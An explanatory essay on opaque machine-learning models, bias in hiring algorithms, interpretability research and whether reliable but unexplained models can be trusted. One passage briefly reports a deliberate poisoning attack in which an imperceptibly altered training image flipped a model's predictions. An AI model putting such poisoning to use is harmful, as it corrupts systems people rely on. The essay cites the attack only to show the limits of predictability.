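# Opaque AI models: whether good results can be trusted without being understood, and what this means for bias amplification

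## How models are trained, and what counts as a good outcome or a bias

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. Engineers collect past cases and run an automatic procedure, called training, that adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit those cases. They do not write out rules for which job applicants to interview or which scans show a tumour. The trained program is called a model. Many models are opaque, which means roughly that the people who build or use them do not know how the models reach their outputs. Some models are also biased, meaning that their outputs shift with a person's sex or race.

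Hiring combines both problems on a large scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of one large vendor, cites a figure that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

### From past decisions to a model

Suppose a company has kept 10,000 old applications and knows which applicants its managers hired. Each application becomes a row of numbers, called inputs, which record things like years of experience, type of degree and whether certain words occur in the résumé. Each row also has a label, which is 1 if the managers hired the applicant and 0 if not. A simple model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The weights are the model's parameters, and it might have a few hundred of them. A neural network chains many such steps together and can have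 millions of parameters, and a large language model has billions or more.

Training also needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the labels, called the loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. For an applicant scored at 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the managers hired her and 1.61 if they turned her down. Training starts with arbitrary parameters. It computes the average loss over a batch of applications, uses calculus to find which way each parameter must move to lower that average, and moves each one slightly. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

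Training can produce a rule that nobody wrote. For example, one input might equal 1 when a résumé contains the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Each application with that word changes the input's weight in proportion to the label minus the score. A rejected applicant whom the model had scored at 0.6 lowers the weight by 0.6 units, and a hired applicant with the same score raises it by 0.4. The weight stops changing when these changes cancel out, which in this simple model happens when the average score of résumés with the word equals the share of them that the managers hired. If the managers hired fewer of these applicants than the rest of their résumés would predict, the weight ends up negative, and an engineer who never looks at it will not know that the model penalizes the word.

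*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a similar case at Amazon, which trained an experimental recruiting tool on a decade of its own résumés. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women colleges. It was presumably more complicated than a weighted sum, but past decisions would affect its parameters in much the same way.

People still make many of the decisions, including the choice of examples, labels, inputs, loss and architecture (the general form of the calculation). One example is pymetrics, a vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Its applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a separate model. The positive examples are the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job, and the negative examples are random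 profiles from the company's database. A score above 0.5 yields "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". The client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as positive examples. Training then determines how much a quick reaction or a cautious bet counts.

Training on the same data with the same loss can also produce more than one rule. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on earlier hiring decisions, which could draw the line between accepted and rejected applicants in many places. Two such lines might each misjudge 10 out of 100 past applicants, one by wrongly rejecting ten women and the other by spreading its ten mistakes over both sexes. Both have an overall error rate of 10%, so a developer who tracks only that figure has no reason to prefer the second.

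A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters could memorise the answers. Engineers therefore hold back some of the data as a test set. They might train the model on 8,000 of the applications and test it on the other 2,000. If it does about as well on the test set, it generalises, meaning that whatever rule it follows also works on cases it wasn't trained on. This holds for new applicants only so far as they resemble the old ones. If the company starts recruiting in another country, a test set from the same company and years as the training data gives little information about how well the model will work on next year's applicants.

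A language model goes through two stages of training before an employer uses it for hiring. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts its parameters so that it gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next, which serves as the label. Post-training uses examples and ratings of good answers to make the model respond to requests instead of merely continuing a text. An employer can then give it a job description and a résumé and ask for a score without supplying any past hiring decisions. Employers can now choose between a general model like this and one trained on hiring data. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a software vendor compares its own model, trained on real hiring data, with several general language models. An employer who chooses a general model usually knows even less about the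 examples behind a score, because the model learned from other people's text and ratings instead of the company's own records.

### Three standards for a good outcome

A good outcome is behaviour that meets the standard used to judge it, regardless of the process that produced it. A hiring model could be judged by at least three standards: agreement with past decisions, success in picking people who will do the job well, and equal treatment of groups. A model can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

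Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied in the past, and 50 of each would have done the job well. The managers hired all 50 of those men but only 30 of those women. Model A copies the managers' decisions exactly, while Model B picks everyone who would have done well.

| | Agrees with past decisions | Right about job performance | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
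| Model B | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

An engineer who tests both models against the managers' decisions will find no errors in Model A and will count Model B as wrong about one applicant in ten. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) makes the general point that when tainted decisions serve as the ground truth, a model that reproduces them performs well by standard evaluation methods. Splitting the data into training and test sets does not reveal this problem, because the same managers produced the labels in both sets.

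An employer that wants to judge by job performance has data only on the people it hired, and no record of how the others would have done. Barocas adds that it is even harder to know how someone would have performed in circumstances free of discrimination. Employers therefore use substitutes such as review scores and length of service. Review scores reflect any prejudice the reviewers have. *Fairness Is Not Enough* notes that a model that aims at length of service may disadvantage groups whose tenure reflects historical or structural conditions rather than how well they worked.

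If only 35 of the 100 women in the example would have done the job well, the two groups would have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom an outcome holds, here 50% for men and 35% for women. A model that predicted performance perfectly would then select men and women at different rates, and so fail a test of equal selection rates. To equalise the rates, it would have to turn away 15 men who would do well, accept 15 women who would not, or mix the two. The figures don't show why the base rates differ. Managers may rate women's work too low, the workplace may be hostile to women, or the difference may stem from schooling, and each explanation would call for a different response.

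Equal treatment can mean that groups pass at similar rates, or that the same CV gets the same score under a man's name and a woman's. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of recruitment models, uses controlled changes to 572 English-language CVs and measures bias separately from validity, meaning how well the scores identify suitable candidates. The main screening model it audits, JEV, matched the leading language models on validity, ran up to 33 times faster, and was more consistent from run to run. It still showed small demographic biases, mainly in response to cues such as names. Whether JEV's outcomes are good therefore depends on whether they are judged on validity or on bias. The experiment also shows only how the model responds to altered CVs, not who gets hired from a real pool of applicants.

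### Bias, selection rates and proxies

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use "bias" in an older, more neutral sense than the everyday accusation, to mean deviation from a standard. They stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They cite figures showing that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both figures differ from women's share of the general population. The percentages alone can't settle whether either difference is wrong, which also depends on a moral baseline and on how the difference came about. Danks and London also describe cases in which a developer might deliberately skew the training data, for instance so that a model for allocating health care does not perpetuate an unjust status quo.

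A bias is a systematic shift in a model's outputs tied to an attribute such as sex or race, whether or not the shift is unfair. Random errors make a model inaccurate but not biased. A model is biased if, for example, it scores women five points lower on average than equally qualified men. A bias can also run against the historical pattern. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), language models that had to choose between equally qualified candidates picked women more often than men. When the models could also decline to choose, they favored white applicants over Black ones for software engineering jobs, in contrast to the forced-choice results. The size of the gaps varied with the model and the job.

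The simplest measure of such a shift compares selection rates, the share of each group that the procedure passes. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Employee Selection Procedures*, guidance from OFCCP, the office that oversees US federal contractors, gives the example of a ratio of 0.50 for women, which means that the employer selected women at half the rate of men. Model A's ratio is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. Under the US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

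Small samples can produce such a ratio by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also require statistical significance. If 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men pass, the ratio is 0.75, but the gap is only about half a standard error, which could easily be chance. If 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men pass, the ratio is the same, but the gap is 4.7 standard errors, far above the usual threshold of 1.96.

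The guidelines may be withdrawn, but the arithmetic is useful with or without the legal threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that an official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the commission had not yet issued a final rule.

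A model that isn't given people's sex can still be biased by sex through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about an attribute the model is not given. Suppose that "women's" appears in the résumés of 20 out of 100 women and 2 out of 100 men. Even with the column for sex deleted, 20 of the 22 résumés containing that word come from women. If a model rejects all 22 and accepts half of everyone else, 40% of the women pass and 49% of the men. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though the model has rejected every woman whose résumé contains the word.

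Deleting the word as well would help only a little, since colleges, sports and career breaks carry some of the same information. Some proxies are also relevant to the job. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of the age at which a person began to program, which differs between the sexes on average and is also related to their experience. Removing it would make the model less accurate, but keeping it lets the social pattern behind the difference influence the model's predictions.

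The pymetrics data show that a model can produce racial disparities with little overt information about applicants. The company's games contain no names, colleges or clubs, and it tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Across all applications from 2018 to 2022, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues counted each position separately, as the US guidelines prescribe, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The study did not test whether the game results predict job performance, so it establishes a bias in the descriptive sense but does not show how much of it an employer could justify.

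An employer with such a model can count whom the model recommends, but usually cannot say what rule it follows. This raises the questions of whether good results by a chosen standard are enough to justify relying on a model that nobody can explain, and how opacity might affect bias. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, note that training data and loss functions can introduce, pass on or magnify statistical biases. Opacity might contribute to that magnification, hide it, or only make it harder to repair. Careful counting can find bias that lies wholly in the outcomes. But to the extent that bias lies in how the model decides, Danks and London warn, inscrutability "may challenge the very notion of human monitoring for bias".

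## What it means for a model to be opaque

A model is opaque to a person who does not know how it reaches its outputs or how it came to work that way. When a hiring model rejects an applicant, she sees only the rejection. The employer also sees her score, and an engineer at the vendor can see every parameter. All three may be unable to say why the model rejected her, but they are missing different information, and what would help the applicant may be useless to the engineer.

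### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) traces opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale of learned models. A vendor may hide its model to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. If the vendor publishes the model, most applicants still can't read code or a table of parameters. Even an expert with full access may be unable to understand a model with millions of interacting parameters, which training has fitted to data without regard to how people reason. A court can order disclosure and an applicant can hire a statistician, but neither step makes a model that large much easier to understand.

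*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" if the institution could find out the reasons but the person affected can't, "standard" if the experts don't know them either, and "deep" if no expert could ever find them out. People use "black box" for both shallow and standard opacity, which causes confusion because a vendor can remove shallow opacity by granting access.

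The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most widely used definition of opacity in 2009, when writing about computer simulations. As Müller quotes it, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". This kind of opacity can be temporary, because the person may learn the missing elements later. Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, which Ratti (2026) applies to machine learning in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A process is essentially opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements.

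Much depends on whether the relevant elements are only the steps of the computation or also include every modelling choice behind it. Knowing all of them is a high bar either way, and most people would not meet it even for their own spreadsheets. In 2018, Durán and Formanek, whom Müller also cites, proposed asking instead whether a person has access to all the steps of the justification and can survey them. This version is more useful for hiring, because it separates having the steps from being able to take them in.

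Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule that the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. Suppose a company's rule is to add five points to an applicant's score for a degree. A programming mistake might make the code skip foreign degrees, and someone who knew only the rule would miss it. Or the code might be correct, but one server might load last month's applicant file, and only a record of that run would reveal the error.

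Engineers usually have a neural network's code, which is fairly short, and can record every number in a run. But they lack functional transparency, because they don't know what rule the parameters together implement.

### Why this output, and why this model?

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A model has prediction opacity when people do not know which real-world patterns the finished model has encoded, and learning opacity when they do not understand how its parameters changed during training. An engineer who asks why a model scored an applicant at 0.3 is asking about the first kind, while one who asks why training produced a model that scores such applicants low is asking about the second.

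A model can be easy to follow even when the process that produced it is hard to explain. For example, a computer might search through millions of possible checklists and return one with five yes-or-no questions. Anyone can follow the finished checklist, but it may be very hard to say why the search returned those five questions.

Learning opacity persists even with full access to the training process. A machine-learning researcher can have the algorithm, settings, data and code, which together describe that process completely, whereas a meteorologist can never measure the whole atmosphere exactly. Yet networks still surprise the people who train them. In benign overfitting, for instance, a network fits even the noise in its training data but still does well on new cases. Stein and Raidl attribute such surprises to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity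 to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context.

Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to initial conditions with a simple model of population growth, in which each generation's size is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the size of the one before. After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 is about 0.53, and one that starts at 0.52 is about 0.996. Neural networks are sensitive to how engineers draw the random starting weights. They cite an experiment in which the same network learned its task with one setting of the random draw and failed to learn it with another. In a second experiment, the choice of setting changed the test error by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl admit that whether these count as small changes at the start is a matter of judgement. But engineers have few principles for choosing a setting, and often have to guess.

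Feedback arises because the adjustment to each weight depends on the current values of the others. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. Changing *a* affects the output only through *b*, so the size of each adjustment to *a* is proportional to *b*. If *b* is zero, *a* does not change. As *b* grows, *a* changes faster, which alters the next adjustment to *b*. With billions of weights, researchers can rarely derive a usable formula for the final values, so they have to run the training, observe the results, and generalise from a limited number of experiments.

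A network's context is its training data and the order in which the data arrives. In the most striking case that Stein and Raidl report, researchers altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the change. The retrained model flipped its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. This was a deliberate attack, so it shows the worst case rather than the usual effect of changing one example. Still, nobody could have foreseen the changed predictions by looking at the data.

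Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that anyone can predict from the data and settings exactly what a network will learn. It gives less reason to doubt that researchers can understand the finished network, since it no longer changes and they can study it for as long as they like. The argument also applies less to simple models. A weighted sum of résumé inputs, trained with the loss described earlier, normally has a single best set of weights, which training will approach from any starting point.

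### Four hard cases

Suppose a vendor publishes a linear model with 10,000 inputs, along with all its weights. For one applicant, 6,000 inputs each raise the total by 0.001 and 4,000 each lower it by 0.001. The total is 2, which converts to a score of 0.88. The rule, the code and the run are all known, and an engineer can work out exactly what would happen if any input changed. But no one can survey 10,000 contributions at once, and leaving out any one of them would move the score by only about 0.0001. The true explanation of why the applicant passed is therefore a long one.

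Single weights can also mislead. If two words nearly always appear together in résumés, different pairs of weights with the same sum will fit the data about equally well. Weights of +0.4 for "women's" and −0.7 for "softball" would then have almost the same effect as 0 and −0.3. Someone who looked up only the weight for "women's" might conclude that the model favours applicants who mention women's clubs, when it lowers nearly all their scores.

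Qwen3-32B, a language model from China that anyone can download, has about 32 billion parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second would take a thousand years and explain little about how the model works. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. Publishing the weights ends one kind of secrecy, though the training data may remain secret. The model is still opaque because of its scale.

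Suppose an employer uses a secret formula that gives applicants two points for each year of experience and five for a degree, and rejects everyone who scores below 15. The employer understands the formula, but it is opaque to applicants because they haven't been shown it. An applicant who saw her scores and guessed that the formula was a weighted sum could work it out with three made-up applications: one with no experience and no degree, one with a year of experience, and one with a degree. So a system can be a black box, in the sense that outsiders aren't allowed to see how it works, and still be easy for them to understand.

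A human recruiter is opaque by Humphreys's definition, even to herself, because no one knows all the relevant processes in her brain. Employers accept this because they seldom want a full account of how she reached a decision. Müller argues that people ask each other for justification "to an extent", and ask for more when the stakes are high. He cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than they do people.

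That charge has some merit, but the two cases differ. A recruiter can give reasons that a colleague can challenge, although they may not be the reasons she decided as she did. Testers can have a model score the same CV a thousand times with one word changed, whereas a recruiter would soon notice the test. A reliabilist, who holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, would ignore these differences and compare the track records of the recruiter and the model.

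### The 2026 dispute over readable neurons

Even computer scientists struggle to say why AI systems produce particular outputs, as Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*. Many researchers who look inside networks begin with neurons, small units that each combine weighted inputs into one number, called an activation. A large language model has a great many neurons.

For years most researchers thought individual neurons were a poor place to look for a model's concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the original.

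In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people behind the cat-and-car example, withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate, the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

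Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% made no sense yet. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

Part of that jump comes from better tools and part from a broader view of what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata sees this as a single job that has spread to neighbouring topics, but a stricter reader might count three. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

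Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders. This weakens one reason for using the second model.

Cammarata's own team followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy test, since a description such as "ships" will rule out most random passages. In a harder test, the model had to predict the neuron's activation word by word. Replacing the real activations with these simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage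 from switching the neuron off. The team also acknowledges that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires, instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is based on occasions and Cammarata's on neurons, so they can't be compared directly, but both suggest that researchers had overestimated how much neurons mix unrelated concepts.

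Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to the news summary. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, the news summary reports.

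Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose main function someone can state, while Hilton's is the share of the model's workings that anyone can explain, including how the neurons act together.

### From a neuron to a whole decision

Readable neurons would help someone check a hiring model. If a neuron responds to women's colleges, an engineer could see whether it is active on a given résumé, then switch it off and see whether the score changes. That would be a far better lead than a table of 32 billion numbers, but it would still fall far short of explaining the decision.

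One obstacle is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues found that discarding the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they tested raised the loss by only 2.9%. According to a pseudonymous follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), this left 320 neurons in each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a model with 40 layers like these, a résumé of 600 tokens would involve about 7.7 million activations. Its tests of 23 open models also showed that the problem grows with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

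The discarded activations may matter too. The 2.9% rise is an average over a lot of text, and the effect on a few kinds of résumé could be larger. Biases in hiring scores are often only a few points, so an account of the model that is nearly complete on average might leave out the bias an auditor is looking for.

Combinations of neurons are even harder to understand. Suppose a model gives a CV 70 points. Adding a career break makes no difference under a man's name, but lowers the score to 60 under a woman's name. One neuron responds to career breaks and another to women's names. Each has one clear job, but correct descriptions of both would not reveal the penalty, because it depends on what later layers do when both neurons are active. A good description of a later neuron would expose the problem if that neuron alone responded to the combination, but if the penalty is spread in small pieces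 over hundreds of neurons, an engineer could read every description and miss it. According to the news summary, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

The evidence on factual recall suggests that information is often spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If judgements about applicants work the same way, the explanation of a score would resemble the linear model with 10,000 inputs. Each item would be understandable, but the list would be too long to survey. The network would be harder to understand than the linear model because its items also affect one another.

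Descriptions of neurons are even less useful for explaining why training produced them. Cammarata has started to study this by watching neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Stein and Raidl think coarse descriptions like this might make training easier to understand. But this description does not identify which old hiring decisions or web pages led a model to mark down career breaks.

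All these results come from models whose weights are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) predicts that at least some of the methods will carry over to the leading labs' closed models, but notes that outsiders don't know whether they do. An employer that rents a closed model to screen applicants can't find out, because it has no access to the model's neurons.

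## Whether reliable results are enough when nobody can explain them

An employer that can't inspect the model it rents can still record whom the model recommended and check a year later how those people did. If nearly all of them did well, the employer has some reason to believe the next recommendation, even though nobody can say what rule the model follows. Philosophers were asking whether that kind of reason is good enough long before software existed, because people also trust their eyesight and memory without knowing how either works.

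### The case for trusting a good record

Reliabilists think reliable results can be enough, even when nobody can explain them. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) explains the view with the philosopher Richard Feldman's example of two bird-watchers who see a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both identify it correctly, but the novice is guessing, while the expert recognises the bird. On the reliabilist view, only the expert's belief is justified, because her way of identifying birds usually gives the right answer, even though she could not describe what her brain does when she recognises one. The paper replaces the expert with a well-trained image classifier, and suggests that people who act on the outputs of such models are already, knowingly or not, reliabilists.

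The full argument for opaque models adds two premises to reliabilism. The first is that outsiders can establish a model's reliability without knowing how it works. The second is that requiring that models be understood would either make them less accurate or rule out practices that almost everyone accepts.

The philosopher Juan Durán has worked out a detailed version of this view, called computational reliabilism. According to Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was generated by a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. The system must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, so a good record so far is not enough.

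Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán looks for "reliability indicators" outside the model's workings. Some are technical, such as error rates and how carefully developers collected the data. Others concern whether the model's inputs and categories fit what experts know, or whether other researchers have replicated and debated its results. For a hiring model, the indicators might include its error rate on held-out applications, a psychologist's judgement that the inputs are relevant to the job, and a replication at another firm. Durán compares this to a microscope, whose users rely on the laws of optics, their own training and colleagues who can judge a disputed observation. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

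A second program could instead be used to explain the first. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that this only moves the problem to the second program, which may be just as opaque. If it reports that a skin-cancer classifier relied on a mole's shape and colour, a doctor still needs a reason to believe the report. This is a good objection to taking explanations at face value, but they can still be used as evidence, and Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency among the indicators of reliability.

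The strongest example on the reliabilist side is AlphaFold, a deep learning model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Beisbart, it won the field's regular prediction contest in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, did extremely well in 2020. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data indicate that a high share of these predictions are very accurate. Beisbart thinks we are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

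The way biologists tested AlphaFold matters as much as its score. Entrants in the contest predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can tune a model to the answers. The laboratory results don't depend on the model or on anyone's opinion of a protein. A sceptic can also check a prediction by experiment. Given these checks, it would be strange to withhold belief until someone had explained the network's parameters.

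Doctors already use some treatments without knowing how they work, relying on trials instead. The philosopher Alex London points out that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood it, and that nobody can yet explain why lithium helps people with mood disorders. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote London's warning that any preference for less accurate models carries risks for patients. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* urges doctors to avoid straightforward uses of black-box systems, but calls the comparison with drugs the best objection to its own position. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the related charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice".

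Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. Some of the arguments for explainability they collected are based on differences between drugs and models. A drug's effects in a trial often carry over to ordinary hospitals, but a model's accuracy may not. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, yet poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade. Another argument is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she weighed. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor using a model could compare her patient with the people in its training data, which is true if the developers describe those people.

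London's comparison shows that a treatment or a model need not be rejected just because nobody knows how it works. But lithium became acceptable because it was tested in trials, so the comparison doesn't justify using a hiring model that nobody has tested in a similar way.

### Reliable for which cases?

Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so they also land in pools of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues use dragonflies as an example of how a generally reliable process can produce false beliefs. This method works well wherever there is water and no oil, but it can fail elsewhere without the method itself changing.

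*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a similar failure in cosmology. A model trained on simulated universes could infer the density of matter in a universe to within about 10% from data on a single galaxy. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations could not do this for galaxies from another family, or vice versa. Because the network was opaque, nobody could easily find out why.

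A reliabilist can reply that the tests didn't cover the second family, so beliefs about those galaxies were never justified. That seems right, but then the claim "this model is reliable" is incomplete until someone says for which cases.

Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions under which astronomers may rely on opaque methods. Astronomers have a practical reason to want such methods, since the team behind the first image of a black hole collects data faster than it can analyse them. The image it published in 2024 used observations from 2018. Under the proposed conditions, the training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should track the biases that their design choices introduce. The method should also work well on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. When researchers then apply it to something new, its results should agree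 with those of independent methods. Where these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for explanations.

A hiring model would have trouble meeting the last two conditions. An employer can check whether the model was right only for the applicants it hired. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they learned from similar decisions. Two vendors' models might both score applicants lower for career breaks because managers at both vendors' clients did. Doboszewski and Elder raise the same worry about PRIMO, a method that sharpens images of black holes. PRIMO builds on earlier results from the same observations, so its agreement with those results is weaker evidence than it seems.

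Smart and colleagues advise users to keep checking whether a model still fits the population it serves. In hiring, that check is slow. If a model starts to misjudge applicants in January, the employer may not find out until the following January, when the new staff have their first reviews.

Even in a stable population, a model with good average accuracy can perform badly for one group. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 applicants have had conventional careers and 50 are returning after a long break. The model is right about 912 of the first group (96%) and 30 of the second (60%), so its overall accuracy is 94.2%. If it rejects someone returning from a break, an employer who relies on the overall figure will overestimate the model's accuracy for that group.

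Any belief comes from a process that can be described broadly or narrowly, and how reliable the process is depends on the description. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman raised it as an objection to reliabilism in 1998. Reporting a model's accuracy for each group would show where it is less reliable, but this can't be done for every group. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 applications would leave an average of about ten people in each, too few to estimate an error rate. Someone has to decide which groups to check, and that takes some idea of where the model might go wrong.

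Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. A program that calculates chemotherapy doses could be right 999 times out of 1,000 and recommend a lethal dose the other time. It would be reliable in the sense that it is usually right, but no hospital should use it unsupervised. Paul Humphreys raised this problem of statistically insignificant but serious errors, and Durán acknowledges it.

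### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the networks assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a weighted sum like the simple hiring model described earlier, did so 77% of the time.

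The project team decided not to use the networks on patients. A less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital sent patients with asthma home because of their low predicted risk, they would lose the care that had lowered it.

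Some invented figures show why ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose 11% of patients die overall, while 5% of those with asthma die under intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is correct, and testing it on held-out data will show this, because the same hospitals treated those patients. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the death rate among asthma patients quadruples.

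Nobody found the asthma pattern inside the neural network. The team presumed that the network had learned it because the rule-based model had. They knew several ways to fix this problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns they did not know about. For instance, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the network might have learned a similar pattern from that. The project chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

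The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the project's data from 14,199 patients. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease and suspects that the old network had also learned to treat heart disease and chest pain as signs of lower risk.

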